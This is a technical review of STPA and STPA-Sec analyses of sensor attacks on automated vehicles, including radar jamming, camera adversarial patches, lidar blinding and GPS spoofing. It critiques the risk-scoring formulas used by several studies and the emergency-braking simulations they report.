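Shimizu and colleagues wanted to find out how much interference a car's sensors can take before the car becomes unsafe, and they used STPA to choose which situations to simulate. Their car has radar, cameras and lidar, and its emergency braking system (AEB) can warn the driver.

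They began with five safety constraints and found 21 unsafe control actions that could break them. Fourteen of these concern AEB, and the other seven presumably involve the collision warning or the driver's pedals, which are also in the control structure. They derived 15 hazard scenarios from the unsafe control actions. They then collected published attacks on the three sensors, sorted them into 11 types by the events they cause, and linked them to the hazard scenarios, which produced 102 attack scenarios.

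The company's technical report of the following year, in which the work appears as Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Framework for Sensor Attack Resistance*, lists the attacks:

| Sensor | Attacks that hinder detection | Attacks that deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Jamming | False distance; false speed; spoofing |
| Camera | A patch that hides one object; a patch that disrupts detection as a whole; altered road markings (not in the simulator) | Projected people or cars (not in the simulator) |
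| Lidar | Shining a laser at the sensor; absorbing the sensor's own laser light | Spoofing |

The figure of 102 is not very impressive, because 15 scenarios and 11 attack types allow 165 pairings. The method produces a large total almost automatically, and many of the pairs must differ only in the name of the attack. The order of work is more valuable. Shimizu and colleagues knew what the car had to do before they looked at any attack, so they could trace every attack on the list to a constraint it would break.

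This means the analysis can include only attacks that have already been published. It also keeps all the sensors inside one box, following the decision discussed earlier. The analyst attaches attacks to sensors one at a time, and nothing in the structure prompts the analyst to consider what the other sensors report during an attack.

### Two ways to miss the same pedestrian

Shimizu and colleagues carry one constraint, SC1, through their whole analysis. When the nearest object in front is within a defined distance, the car must brake within a defined time to slow down and stop. It resembles the first constraint in Sharma and colleagues' analysis but adds a time limit, so braking late also violates it. SC1 cannot be tested until the distance and time are given values.

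The 2021 paper gives only totals for the next step, but the 2022 report includes an example. The unsafe control action is that the brake command does not reach the vehicle, which then collides without AEB having acted. This could mean either that the controller never sends the command or that something blocks it on the way. In the hazard scenario, the braking unit sends no command because it receives false information that there is no object.

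In the camera version, a pedestrian is in front of the car and an adversarial patch disturbs the object detection. The camera records the scene accurately, but the neural network that interprets the image (YOLOv2 in the simulator) does not detect the pedestrian, so the braking unit has no object to brake for.

In the radar version, an attacker jams the radar. The simulator's radar uses a standard detection rule, constant false alarm rate (CFAR), which accepts an echo as an object only if it exceeds a threshold set by the surrounding noise. Jamming raises the noise and therefore the threshold. The pedestrian's echo is still there but no longer exceeds the threshold, so the braking unit again has no object to respond to.

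A blinded lidar, as in the earlier pedestrian example, would complete the set.

Shimizu and colleagues put the camera and radar versions under the same hazard scenario, "AEB does not work due to sensor failure". This is reasonable for choosing simulations, because the car behaves the same way in both, but it is less helpful for choosing defences. A jammed radar can in principle detect the jump in its noise level and report that it is unreliable. The camera with the patch has no such fault to detect, because its image is normal and the road is perceived as empty.

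### Jamming the radar in simulation

The simulator combines a model of the car and its sensors with a three-dimensional street scene. Shimizu and colleagues used the AEB test scenarios from the Japanese and European consumer crash-test programmes, 278 including variations. The published results come from one scenario, in which a pedestrian walks out from behind stationary vehicles on the near side of the road. This scenario is demanding even without an attacker because no sensor can detect the pedestrian until late.

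The car travels at 25 km/h, and its radar transmits at 10 dBm, or 10 milliwatts. According to the 2022 report, the jammer ahead of the car transmits at 5 to 30 dBm and starts 30 to 100 metres away. At 30 dBm, it transmits 1 watt, a hundred times as much as the car's radar. Even at equal power, the jammer has an advantage because its signal travels only one way and weakens with the square of the distance, while the radar's signal travels to the pedestrian and back and weakens with the fourth power.

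In the first test, AEB used radar alone. As expected, the car was more likely to hit the pedestrian when the jammer was stronger or closer. Shimizu and colleagues take this as proof that the simulation is valid, but they report no comparison with a real radar, so the result shows only that the model responds to jamming in a plausible way.

For the second test, they fixed the jammer at 30 metres and 10 dBm and ran the scene first with radar alone, then with radar and camera. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian only when the distance was close to zero, and it crashed. At 25 km/h, the car needs roughly 3 metres to stop under hard braking, so even a detection 2 metres away would have been too late. With the camera added, the car stopped safely.

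The test combines the sensors by concatenation, which joins their lists of detections into one. An object that only the camera detects therefore stays on the list. This helps when an attacker is trying to hide an object, because one unaffected sensor is enough to detect it. But a phantom object from any sensor also gets onto the list, and only the tracking software can then filter it out before the vehicle brakes.

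The test also did not attack the camera. The analysis had produced a camera patch scenario, but the simulation includes only the radar jamming. If the car combines the detection lists from both sensors, a patch alone would probably do little harm as long as the radar detected the pedestrian. The scenario as written, in which AEB fails because the camera's output is wrong, fits a car that relies on the camera alone or requires both sensors to agree. Later work has attacked both sensors, but *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacks them in separate experiments, so one sensor is unaffected each time.

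There are no results for lidar. The 2021 analysis describes blinding but not spoofing, and AEB did not use lidar in either of these tests. The simulator described in 2022 supports lidar spoofing, but the report gives no outcome for it.

Shimizu and colleagues designed a check for SC1 that compares what AEB did with what it would have done with perfect information. The simulator can make this comparison because it has the true positions and speeds of all objects as well as the measured ones. In the published runs, however, the simulation stops when the car hits the pedestrian, not when it breaks SC1, so a car that braked later than SC1 allows but stopped a few centimetres short would count as safe.

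### Two readings out of two, or nine out of twelve

Sensors sometimes report objects that are not there, so tracking software usually waits for confirmation, often by accepting an object only if it appears in at least M of the last N readings. Shimizu and colleagues compared two settings under jamming, 2 out of 2 and 9 out of 12. The 2-out-of-2 setting led to fewer crashes, but the car sometimes braked too early.

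The difference can be large. Suppose jamming leaves the radar able to detect the pedestrian in half of its readings, each independent of the others. Two readings in a row then both succeed 25 per cent of the time, and the radar soon gets another try, but at least nine out of twelve succeed only about 7 per cent of the time. Waiting for nine detections also delays braking. If the radar took ten readings a second, nine would take nearly a second, in which a car at 25 km/h travels about 6 metres, twice its braking distance.

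The longer rule rejects noise much better. A false detection that appears in one reading out of ten passes the 2-out-of-2 test once in a hundred tries and the 9-out-of-12 test less than once in a million. But this advantage depends on the errors being random. An attacker who can keep a phantom in every reading will satisfy either rule, and the longer one only delays the braking slightly. The longer rule also makes it easier to hide a pedestrian, because the attacker only has to spoil four readings out of twelve.

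The two settings differ in both the number of readings and the share that must agree, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Comparing 2 out of 2 with 12 out of 12, or 3 out of 4 with 9 out of 12, would have separated the two effects by keeping the share constant.

Shimizu and colleagues described the early braking as uncomfortable in 2021, but their 2022 report treats needless sudden braking as an accident in its own right, in which the occupants are injured or a following vehicle hits the car. The report gives this accident its own constraint, that AEB must not slow the car when no collision threatens. The English edition, *Framework for Evaluating Sensor Attack Resistance* (Shimizu, Mori and colleagues, 2022), concludes that a designer choosing M and N has to consider this constraint along with SC1. This is the clearest case in either AEB study of a simulation result feeding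 back into the analysis. Otherwise the 2022 report repeats the jamming comparison and adds no test of the camera or of several sensors together.

### An emergency brake that shares the deceived camera

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is a later simulation study that does not use STPA. It tested OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that runs in more than 300 car models and steers and controls speed mainly from a camera. The researchers reproduced the effect of a patch on the back of the car ahead by falsifying the distance estimate by 10 to 38 metres, using values from earlier attacks. The car running OpenPilot approached at 50 miles per hour in six traffic situations.

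With no safeguards, all 120 runs ended in an accident. AEB prevented 19 per cent of these accidents when it used the same falsified data, and all of them when it had an independent source of data. A simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 40 per cent, but the driverless car in Sharma and colleagues' analysis would have no driver to intervene.

Sharma and colleagues stress that AEB is independent of the normal braking system, but in their control structure AEB gets all its information through a single state estimator. If the normal driving functions use the same sensors, a patch could disable both ordinary and emergency braking, and their separation would not help much.

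The perfect score warrants some caution because Chen and colleagues defined the independent source as secure and did not attack it. They also inserted the errors into the software's output instead of showing a patch to a camera. The comparison shows how much depends on having an independent source, but not that a real radar or lidar would be one.

The same experiments revealed a conflict between AEB and the driver that neither AEB analysis covers. When the simulated attack falsified both the distance and the steering, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents. With AEB and a check on the car's commands added, the figure dropped to about half. AEB had priority over the driver, and it sometimes took control when the car needed steering more than braking. Shimizu and colleagues already include the driver in their control structure, so an analyst could add an unsafe control action in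 which AEB overrides the driver while the driver is steering the car back into its lane.

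## Camera classification under stickers, projections and adversarial images

In both AEB studies, a deceived camera is one attack among several. Ghosh's 2024 dissertation at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, sponsored by Ford, looks only at the camera and the learned software that classifies the objects in its images. Unlike the two AEB teams, Ghosh calls the method STPA-Sec. Much of the dissertation is about vehicles driven by a remote operator, but the perception analysis applies to any automated car. Ghosh, Zaboli, Hong and Kwon had published the approach in *IEEE Access* in 2023 as *An integrated approach of threat analysis for autonomous vehicles perception system*.

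Ghosh analysed the same classifier first using the ISO/SAE 21434 procedure and then using STPA-Sec, and combined the two into a third method with its own risk formula. Such side-by-side comparisons are rare, but one analyst did both analyses and offers the ratings only as examples.

### Purpose, losses and hazards

The STPA-Sec half opens with a three-part purpose statement. The subsystem uses a camera and AI-based algorithms to classify the objects detected around the vehicle so that the vehicle can follow traffic rules.

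Ghosh then lists eight losses, including death or injury, damage to the vehicle or public property, legal consequences, lower vehicle sales and harm to investment. Loss of intellectual property appears twice, as L-7 and L-8. L-8 was probably meant to be a different loss, because Ghosh links it to both driving hazards, and hitting a pedestrian would not cause a loss of intellectual property.

There are three hazards:

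- H-1: the vehicle does not stop or manoeuvre appropriately when an object is in its path.
- H-2: the vehicle reacts to an object in its path that does not exist or is insignificant.
- H-3: a detail of the design or implementation is exposed to the outside world.

A hidden object leads to H-1 and a phantom object leads to H-2, so the analysis covers both errors from the start. H-2 also includes harmless real objects, such as a drifting plastic bag that the classifier mistakes for something solid.

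A stop sign with stickers fits less well, because the sign stands beside the road and not in the vehicle's path. If the car runs the sign while another car is crossing, that is H-1. Running it at an empty junction meets none of the three hazards, even though the purpose statement says the car should follow traffic rules. Ghosh's other analysis lists traffic violations and gives a misclassification at a four-way stop as an example. Adding traffic violations as a fourth hazard in the STPA-Sec half would cover the empty-junction case.

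H-1 and H-2 also describe what the vehicle does, whereas Leveson and Thomas say a hazard should be a system state. "Does not stop when an object is in its path" is almost an unsafe control action, which may be why Ghosh could omit a separate step for identifying such actions.

### A diagram of services that includes the road

Unlike the control structures described so far, Ghosh's shows the classifier as part of service-oriented software, in which small programs publish data and other programs subscribe to it. Carmakers are moving towards this kind of software. The diagram groups its elements into driving features such as a highway autopilot, services such as image processing and motion planning, and resources such as sensors, actuators and computers. Ghosh adds another group for the vehicle's physical interaction with its surroundings. This group includes the objects on the road, which appear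 in the same diagram as the camera and the classifier.

Whether to include the sensors in the analysis is a choice. *Technical Report* (2022), on automating threat analysis for service-based vehicle software, also combines STPA with ISO/SAE 21434, and it uses the architecture of the Apollo driving system as its example. Its system boundary leaves out the sensors themselves, including lidar and the GPS radio. Its example hazard is an unintended distance between the vehicle and other objects. A lidar attack could cause that hazard, but the analysis can represent the attack only as bad input from outside the boundary.

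The service diagram shows which program receives data from which, but not the car's process model or the commands that follow from it. An analyst can see that a wrong classification reaches motion planning, but has to work out separately whether the car then fails to brake.

### Unsecure elements instead of unsafe commands

In the third step, Ghosh replaces unsafe control actions with "unsecure elements". For each element in the diagram, the analyst considers confidentiality, integrity and availability, the same properties used for assets in ISO/SAE 21434. Ghosh splits integrity into content and timing.

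| Property | Unsecure state of the classifier | Hazard | Closest type of unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | It sends classifications to services that have not subscribed | H-3 | None |
| Integrity of content | It classifies an object incorrectly | H-1, H-2 | Given when it should not be |
| Integrity of timing | It delivers the result late, or early | H-1 if late, H-2 if early | Too early or too late |
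| Availability | It delivers no result | H-1 | Not given |

The last column is an addition to Ghosh's scheme, and the matches are approximate. Nothing in the scheme corresponds to a command that the controller stops too soon or holds too long. If a pedestrian disappears from the data halfway through braking, the analyst has to classify the disappearance as an availability problem.

The replacement does, though, let Ghosh ask the same questions about a road sign or a pedestrian's coat as about a piece of software. Such objects give no commands, so they have no unsafe control actions, but they can still have the wrong appearance. This gives two entries for objects on the road. In USecIC-3, the object has an incorrect visual property, which can lead to H-1 or H-2. In USecA-3, the camera cannot perceive the object's visual properties at all, which leads to H-1.

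The entry "Incorrectly classified object" leaves out the condition that makes an error dangerous, such as a pedestrian within stopping distance. It covers that case, but it also covers a van labelled as a lorry, which may make no difference to the driving. Reversing the entry gives only the unhelpful constraint that the classifier must not be wrong. Reversing USecIC-3 is no better, since it would require every object on the road to look the way it should.

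### Six ways to give an object the wrong appearance

Ghosh looks for causes by pairing a "what" with a "how". There are 13 whats, including service interfaces, optics, temperature and power supply. The hows are nine kinds of vulnerability, such as those in the network, memory, the algorithm or human behaviour. One kind, "cyber-physical vulnerability", covers attacks through the physical world.

The published table contains 27 causes, which Ghosh presents as examples. The first 21 are software problems such as a blocked service interface or a replayed message. The other six, CF22 to CF27, belong to USecIC-3.

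| Cause | Vulnerability | Remedy Ghosh names for it |
|---|---|---|
| CF22: physical damage to the object | Cyber-physical | None |
| CF23: physical damage to the camera lens | Cyber-physical | None |
| CF24: altered appearance, for example with tape, paint or a mask | Cyber-physical, algorithm | A robust algorithm |
| CF25: artificial projection on the object | Cyber-physical | None |
| CF26: projection on the camera lens | Cyber-physical | None |
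| CF27: adversarial image | Cyber-physical, algorithm | A robust algorithm |

The right-hand column comes from one short paragraph on mitigation, where Ghosh proposes a firewall for network vulnerabilities, access control for memory, encrypted messages for databases and a robust algorithm for flaws in the algorithm. Ghosh proposes no remedy for cyber-physical vulnerabilities, so four of the six causes have no constraint. Ghosh explains that the work is about threat analysis and leaves out detailed mitigation. That is a fair limit for a dissertation chapter, but the analysis stops short of specifying what an engineer should build. The remedies it names are mostly for computers and, like the secure sensor interface in Sharma's thesis, would not protect against a taped sign.

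CF23 and CF26 are also in the wrong place, because they affect the lens and leave the object unchanged. They fit better under USecIC-2, in which the camera provides corrupted data and for which Ghosh lists no causes. The difference matters for defence because lens damage stays in the same part of every image, which gives the car a chance to notice it. Tape on a sign is harder to notice because it moves with the sign, like any other marking.

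Ghosh attributes the projection in CF25 only to the physical world, and the tape in CF24 partly to the algorithm. The classifier gives a wrong answer in both cases, but for different reasons. A network that labels a projected figure as a person has recognised the picture correctly. Training it to be more robust might not help, because it lacks evidence that the figure is solid. If a few strips of tape make the network mistake one sign for another, the fault is in the network itself, and better training is a sensible place to start.

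None of the six causes is developed into a full loss scenario. For CF24, the scenario might be that a pattern on the back of a stationary lorry leads the classifier to report no vehicle there, no other sensor or software in the car reports one either, the planner maintains the car's speed, and H-1 follows. The second condition, that nothing else in the car reports the lorry, is the one an engineer can address, and it is missing from a list of causes.

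### The same classifier under ISO/SAE 21434

For the other half, Ghosh identified seven assets, all inside the vehicle, from the camera's vision to the classifier's code. Six damage scenarios describe what could happen if an attacker compromised them. To find threats, Ghosh used STRIDE, a software industry checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Repudiation and elevation of privilege did not apply, and the other four categories produced 23 threats.

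Ghosh mainly concludes from the comparison that STPA-Sec captures malicious interactions with objects and people on the road, whereas the standard is intended for a vehicle's electrical and electronic parts. Ghosh also prefers to link threats to specific causes, because a carmaker can then direct its security resources more precisely than if it protected whole assets. Ghosh credits the standard with a practical way to judge how feasible an attack is, the view of software threats that STRIDE provides, and a built-in risk rating, which STPA-Sec lacks.

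The first point matters most for sensor attacks. *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*, a policy brief from the University of California, Irvine, supports the concern behind it, concluding that the most critical and practical threats are physical attacks that need no access to the vehicle's internal systems.

Ghosh's results are less clear-cut. The asset-based half of the analysis did find a sticker on the lens and a lens-flare attack, because "camera vision" was on the list of assets, but it had no place for the object on the road. Even that omission depends on which assets the analyst chooses. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, also followed ISO/SAE 21434 but counted the network's behaviour and outputs as assets. Their list of threats includes a sticker on another vehicle that makes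 the network detect an empty road, which is the same as CF24. An analyst following the standard can therefore find attacks that use objects on the road, but STPA-Sec makes this more likely, provided that the diagram includes the road.

### Rating a sticker and a lens flare

Ghosh rates the risk of each threat in the standard's half with the formula

R = 1 + I × F

where I is the impact and F the feasibility of the attack. Impact is 0 if negligible, 1 if moderate, 1.5 if major and 2 if severe. To get F, the analyst gives points for the time an attack takes, the expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires, and how limited the opportunity is. More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 counts as High feasibility (F = 2), 14 to 19 as Medium (1.5), 20 to 24 as Low (1), and 25 or more as Very low (0). R therefore runs from 1 to 5.

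A sticker on the camera lens gets 4 points, all for opportunity, because the attacker has to reach the car. Its feasibility is therefore High (F = 2). The worst consequence is a fatal injury, so the impact is I = 2 and the risk is R = 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the maximum.

The lens-flare attack, which Ghosh describes as remote, gets 17 points for time, 6 for expertise, none for knowledge, 4 for opportunity and 7 for equipment, for a total of 34. That total is Very low on Ghosh's scale, which gives F = 0 and R = 1, but the dissertation rates the attack Medium, with F = 1.5 and R = 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.

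This error changes which threats Ghosh selects for treatment. The lens flare is one of three selected because most of their ratings are between 3 and 5. With F = 0, it would rate 1 in every category and would not be selected. Another route to tampering with the camera's vision has 15 points and is labelled High, although 15 points is Medium on the scale. That error doesn't affect the result because each threat takes the rating of its easiest route.

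Either the points or the label for the lens flare attack must be wrong, and a reader cannot tell which. Medium may well be the better judgement. Time accounts for half of the 34 points and the other factors add up to 17, so the attack would count as Medium if time scored no more than 2. Ghosh gives 4 points for roughly a month's work. A car with a vulnerable camera therefore rates 4 or 1 depending on how long the assessor thinks preparation takes. If most of that time goes into developing the attack, preparation will also take less time once the first team has published its results.

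Even with correct arithmetic, the formula has another weakness. When F is 0, the impact drops out of the result, so a potentially fatal attack gets the same rating as a harmless one. An analyst who had identified a fatal scenario with STPA-Sec, a worst-case method, could then overlook it at this step.

Other analysts score similar attacks differently. Ghosh rates putting tape on a traffic sign as highly feasible because a layman can do it in a day with no special equipment. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility of the sticker on a vehicle as only Medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They still rate the risk as High, and they acknowledge that their ratings rest on their own judgement, not on incident data or a panel of experts.

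### Dividing by the chance to respond

For the combined method, Ghosh starts with the STPA-Sec analysis, uses STRIDE to sort its causes into classes of attack, and then rates them with a longer formula:

R = (1 + I × F) / (1 + M)

The mitigation factor M is the sum of controllability (C) and detectability (D), each scored from 0 to 2. This is reasonable, because an attack that the car or its driver can notice and handle is less dangerous than one that nobody notices.

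In the example of the sticker on the lens, I and F stay at 2, so the numerator is 5. The values of C and D used here are invented. If the car is driverless but has a fair chance of noticing that part of its image never changes, then C = 0, D = 1 and R = 5 / 2 = 2.5. With a driver who can sometimes take over, C = 1 and R falls to 5 / 3, or about 1.7. If C and D are both at their maximum, R = 1.

Adding detectability (D) and controllability (C) wrongly treats them as interchangeable. If a car always detects the sticker but cannot respond to it, D = 2 and C = 0, and its risk score falls from 5 to 1.7 even though the collision still happens. Multiplying C by D would correct this case, but it would ignore controllability whenever the attack goes undetected, and a driver can brake for a pedestrian without knowing that the camera has been deceived. Detection reduces risk only if a response follows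 in time, which depends on speed and distance, and the formula includes neither.

### A score for the learned model

Ghosh also adds a robustness factor to the points that determine feasibility, on the grounds that a classifier which resists manipulation makes an attack harder. The new total runs from 0 to 18. Ghosh divides it into three bands, with 0 to 6 as High feasibility, 7 to 12 as Moderate and 13 to 18 as Low, and gives three examples:

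| Example | Evidence about the model | Robustness points | Total points | Feasibility in the dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed-poster attacks on speed-limit signs, with a defence | 80–90 per cent accuracy | 3 | 17 | Low |
| A patch on the back of a lorry, with several defences | AUROC of 0.5–0.6 | 2 | 9 | Moderate |
| Traffic cones in abnormal conditions, with no defence against attack | 65.8 per cent in abnormal conditions | 1 | 8 | High |

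The third row contains another slip, since 8 and 9 fall in the same band.

A model appears to get one point for each kind of condition it handles well: normal, abnormal and adversarial. The first model gets 3 because Ghosh assumes it performs well in normal and abnormal conditions, and the evidence shows that it also does so under attack. The second gets 2 on the same assumption, although its defences do badly. AUROC measures how well a detector separates two classes, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model with almost no working protection against the patch therefore still gets two of the three points, for abilities that do not help against it. Ghosh notes that no published model had results for all three kinds of conditions and that no standard measure of robustness exists.

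Robustness also has too little weight in the score. In the lorry example, the other factors add up to 7, so the total is between 7 and 10 and the feasibility is Moderate whether the model gets 0 points for robustness or 3. Ghosh responds that a weak model also reduces the time, expertise and equipment an attacker needs. Time and equipment do fall by 7 points between the first example and the second, but the two examples involve different attacks on different objects, so the drop can't be attributed to robustness.

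### Impact from crash statistics

The last change concerns impact. Ghosh wanted it to reflect what the classifier fails to recognise, since missing a person is worse than missing a deer, and used crash data from Michigan for December 2022. The formula is

I = S × O + T + Γ

where S is the average severity of injury, O the share of all crashes that involve this kind of object, T the recovery time in months and Γ the financial loss in millions of dollars.

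Of the 198 pedestrians in the data, 23 died, 37 had suspected serious injuries, 114 had minor or possible injuries and 24 were unhurt. Weighting these outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives a severity of 257 / 198, or about 1.3. Pedestrians make up 198 of the 7,840 cases, so O is about 0.025. Ghosh gives the recovery time as 4.65 months, but the sum printed for it comes to 3.77. The financial loss is 259.9 million dollars, assuming 10 million per death and much less per injury.

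With these figures, the formula gives an impact of about 265, but Ghosh says the impact scale runs from 0 to 3. Ghosh does not explain how to convert the formula's result to that scale. Nearly all of the 265 comes from the monetary term, and severity multiplied by occurrence contributes 0.03.

The same formula gives about 205 for vehicles, 27 for cyclists and motorcyclists together, and 23 for animals. Riders rank only slightly above animals because Γ is a total for the month, which had 5,907 cases with animals but only 52 with riders. The loss per case is more than a hundred times as high for riders. Dividing Γ by the number of cases would fix the ranking, but the formula would still add months to dollars.

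O has a deeper problem that better data would not solve. It describes how often ordinary traffic leads to a crash with each kind of object, but an attacker does not choose targets at that rate. Someone who wants a car to fail to detect a cyclist will wait until one appears. An analyst can use crash statistics to judge how bad the outcome would be, but needs a separate estimate of how often a deliberate attack would happen.

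### Whether the scores can be measured

Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) comment in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that Ghosh's combined method addresses specific threats to perception but "complicates risk calculations". The extra terms would be worth the added complexity if analysts could measure them, and some are easier to measure than others. Teams that carry out an attack can record how long it took and what equipment it needed. Analysts can assess controllability in simulation, as Chen and colleagues showed with their simulated driver. Robustness is harder to measure because a test covers only the attacks that somebody has tried, and a model that withstands all of those may fail against a new one.

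The difficulty extends beyond Ghosh. Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven steps they examined in the standard's risk assessment depend on expert opinion. They propose reporting an index of the experts' objectivity alongside the impact and feasibility of each attack. The index averages four scores between 0 and 1, for the experts' certainty, peer review, use of measurable tools and impartiality. The experts assign these scores themselves, so an overconfident team can rate itself highly. Still, a low certainty score would have warned readers about the lens flare.

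*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) considers only how likely it is that anyone would use a given type of attack in daily life. It scores the physical attacks on vehicle perception reported from 2017 to 2023, in eight categories, and accounts for whether an attack is too conspicuous, expensive or hard to deploy. Printed images, flat patches and camouflage stickers scored highest. These correspond most closely to CF24 and CF27, so a carmaker with limited time has some reason to start with those two.

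A ranking also depends less on exact scores than a rating does. In Ghosh's analysis, the sticker on the lens ranks above the lens flare whether the flare is rated 4 or 1.

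## Whole-vehicle analyses: driverless haul trucks and connected cars

The studies of emergency braking and camera classification each start from a single function. Other analyses start from a whole vehicle, a fleet or a work site, so they include people and machines that depend on the vehicle but do not control it. Few of these wider analyses trace an attack to an individual sensor.

### A haul truck, a shovel and a stop command

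In an open-pit mine, shovels load rock into haul trucks. A driverless haul truck is typically a conventional truck fitted with self-driving equipment, and it relies on radio links to the rest of the site. In the MIT master's thesis *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems*, Sidhu (2019) studied the loading area, where such a truck meets a human-operated shovel. One of the thesis advisers, Stuart Madnick, also co-authored the taxi fleet study.

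Sidhu identified safety and cybersecurity hazards, drew a control structure and modelled the states the system can be in. Sidhu then concentrated on one command, "autonomous-stop", which the shovel operator sends to the truck, and worked out when it would be unsecure and wrote corresponding constraints. The loss scenarios led to further requirements for the shovel and truck.

The controller here is a person rather than software, as it was in the AEB studies, and the process model is the person's belief about where the truck is and whether it is moving. Sidhu's abstract mentions no attack on GPS, lidar or radar, and the most obvious way to disturb a command between two machines is to block or forge the message. But a sensor attack could also lead to an unsafe stop command if the operator relies on a display of the truck's reported position. The table illustrates this and does not come from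 the thesis.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example with the stop command | What the display wrongly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not stop a truck that is rolling towards a worker | The truck is standing still |
| Given | The operator stops the truck on a haul road with another truck close behind | The truck is already in the loading area |
| Given too late | The operator stops the truck after it has passed its loading position | The truck is several metres farther back |
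| Stopped too soon | The operator releases the truck while somebody is still beside it | The truck is in a different bay, away from the worker |

Sidhu extended STPA-Sec with modified attack trees to find the causes of unsafe or unsecure control actions. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and branches down into the ways of reaching it, some of which require several conditions at once. Sidhu put the control action at the top instead. For the first row of the table, one branch might require both that the display shows a stationary truck and that the operator cannot see the real one. The site could intervene on either condition, by making the display more reliable or giving the operator a direct view.

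Sidhu concluded that this combination performed better than any single method from the SAE J3061 guidebook, judging by the process and by the quality and number of the threats it found. Two methods together have an advantage over one, so the result doesn't show how much STPA-Sec contributed. Sidhu also concluded, more usefully for analysts, that the trees structured the writing of scenarios and made each one traceable. This helps with the step where, according to Thomas, newcomers to STPA get stuck.

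### A false position that the whole site shares

Several whole-vehicle analyses include an outcome that GPS spoofing could cause. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) describes an adversary who broadcasts false GPS data to divert a car onto hazardous roads. That outcome would fit the unsafe-road hazard in Lee and Madnick's taxi study, although none of the unsafe control actions they publish concerns the car's position.

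The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* applies STPA to a site with autonomous work machines. It is a safety analysis and does not include attackers. Its hazards include a machine entering a dangerous area and a machine failing to keep a safe distance from people on site. Under remote control, an operator's request goes to a fleet control server, so the control structure already contains controllers outside the machine that could act on a false position.

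None of these analyses traces the error through a site, but an invented example shows what could happen. Suppose GPS spoofing makes a truck's calculated position 8 metres too far east. The truck corrects its course to stay on its planned route and ends up 8 metres too far west. It reports the false position to the fleet server, which shows the truck on its route. A safeguard that stops any truck outside its permitted area uses the same false position, so it doesn't stop this one. The driver of a nearby manned vehicle sees the false position on a display and expects the truck to pass at a safe distance.

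The truck's lidar or radar might still detect that vehicle, because both measure distance directly. They would help less at an edge where the ground falls away, because little there would return an echo. The permitted-area safeguard would fail in both situations, because its only input is the position it is supposed to check.

A site's fleet server could also detect spoofing by checking whether two trucks are reporting the same place. Receivers that pick up the same false signals from one transmitter calculate nearly the same position, even if they are some distance apart. Someone who drew only one truck in the control structure would be unlikely to think of this check. It fails if the false signals reach only one truck.

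ISO 17757, a safety standard for autonomous machines, prescribes a controlled-access operating zone where the site monitors people and manned machines. If that monitoring depends on GPS, the control structure needs an arrow from the satellite signals to both the access control and the trucks.

Analysts disagree about how much the cause of a false position matters. In *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security*, Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2021) describe a method called SAFE that considers only how an input is wrong, not whether a fault or an attacker caused it. This keeps an analysis short, and a truck 8 metres off course is in the same danger either way. Liew and colleagues, whose case study is a home energy storage system, object that knowing the cause leads to better-planned measures. If nobody could realistically inject a message into a cable,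 they argue, making the cable reliable may be cheaper than making an old component filter its messages.

Their reply is convincing for GPS. Reflections from a pit wall can also shift a calculated position, but they usually change as the truck moves, so averaging over time helps. Averaging helps much less against an attacker who keeps the error steady. An analyst can group the causes when looking for hazards but still has to separate them when choosing a defence.

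### Countermeasures for each level of automation

A warning that the GPS position is unreliable may be enough for a car with an attentive driver but useless without one. Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Cui (2018), in *Integrating Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Security Analysis Using STPA Method*, account for this in their procedure by using the levels in SAE J3016, the international standard that grades driving automation from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Their method, which they do not call STPA-Sec, uses STPA for the safety analysis and a separate scheme, the six-step model, to connect safety with security throughout the vehicle's life.

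The six-step model has the analyst build six lists, one at each step:

1. the functions the system performs
2. its structure
3. its possible failures
4. safety countermeasures
5. possible attacks
6. security countermeasures

Tables record how the entries in different lists affect each other. For a false position, the function might be keeping to a route, and the structure would include the GPS receiver and the map. The failure is the receiver reporting the wrong position, and one safety countermeasure is to compare that position with the distance the wheels have travelled. When the analyst adds GPS spoofing at the fifth step, the tables show that this comparison already gives some protection against it. They would also show conflicts, such as a rule that stops the car whenever two positions disagree, which would let an attacker stop it in a motorway lane.

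*Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022), the report on service-based vehicle software, describes the 2018 approach as deriving threats from failures that lead to hazardous events. An analyst who starts from failures can miss some sensor attacks. Blinding a lidar or spoofing a GPS receiver is easy to find this way because the effect resembles a fault in the sensor. An adversarial patch doesn't resemble the failure of any component, so the analyst will find it only by counting a wrong classification as a failure.

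The 2018 abstract includes no specific sensor attack or countermeasure, so the next table illustrates the idea with a false GPS position.

| Level | Who can correct the error | Countermeasure that could work |
|---|---|---|
| 2: the driver supervises constantly | The driver, at once | Warn the driver that the position is unreliable |
| 3: the driver takes over on request | The driver, after a delay | Keep the car in its lane with other sensors until the driver responds |
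| 4: the car drives itself under set conditions | Only the car | Reach a safe stopping place without GPS |

The level 3 countermeasure has to include everything the car needs to stay safe until the driver responds. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 280 metres without a trustworthy position if the driver takes 10 seconds to respond. A haul truck with nobody on board belongs with the level 4 case, although J3016 is for road vehicles.

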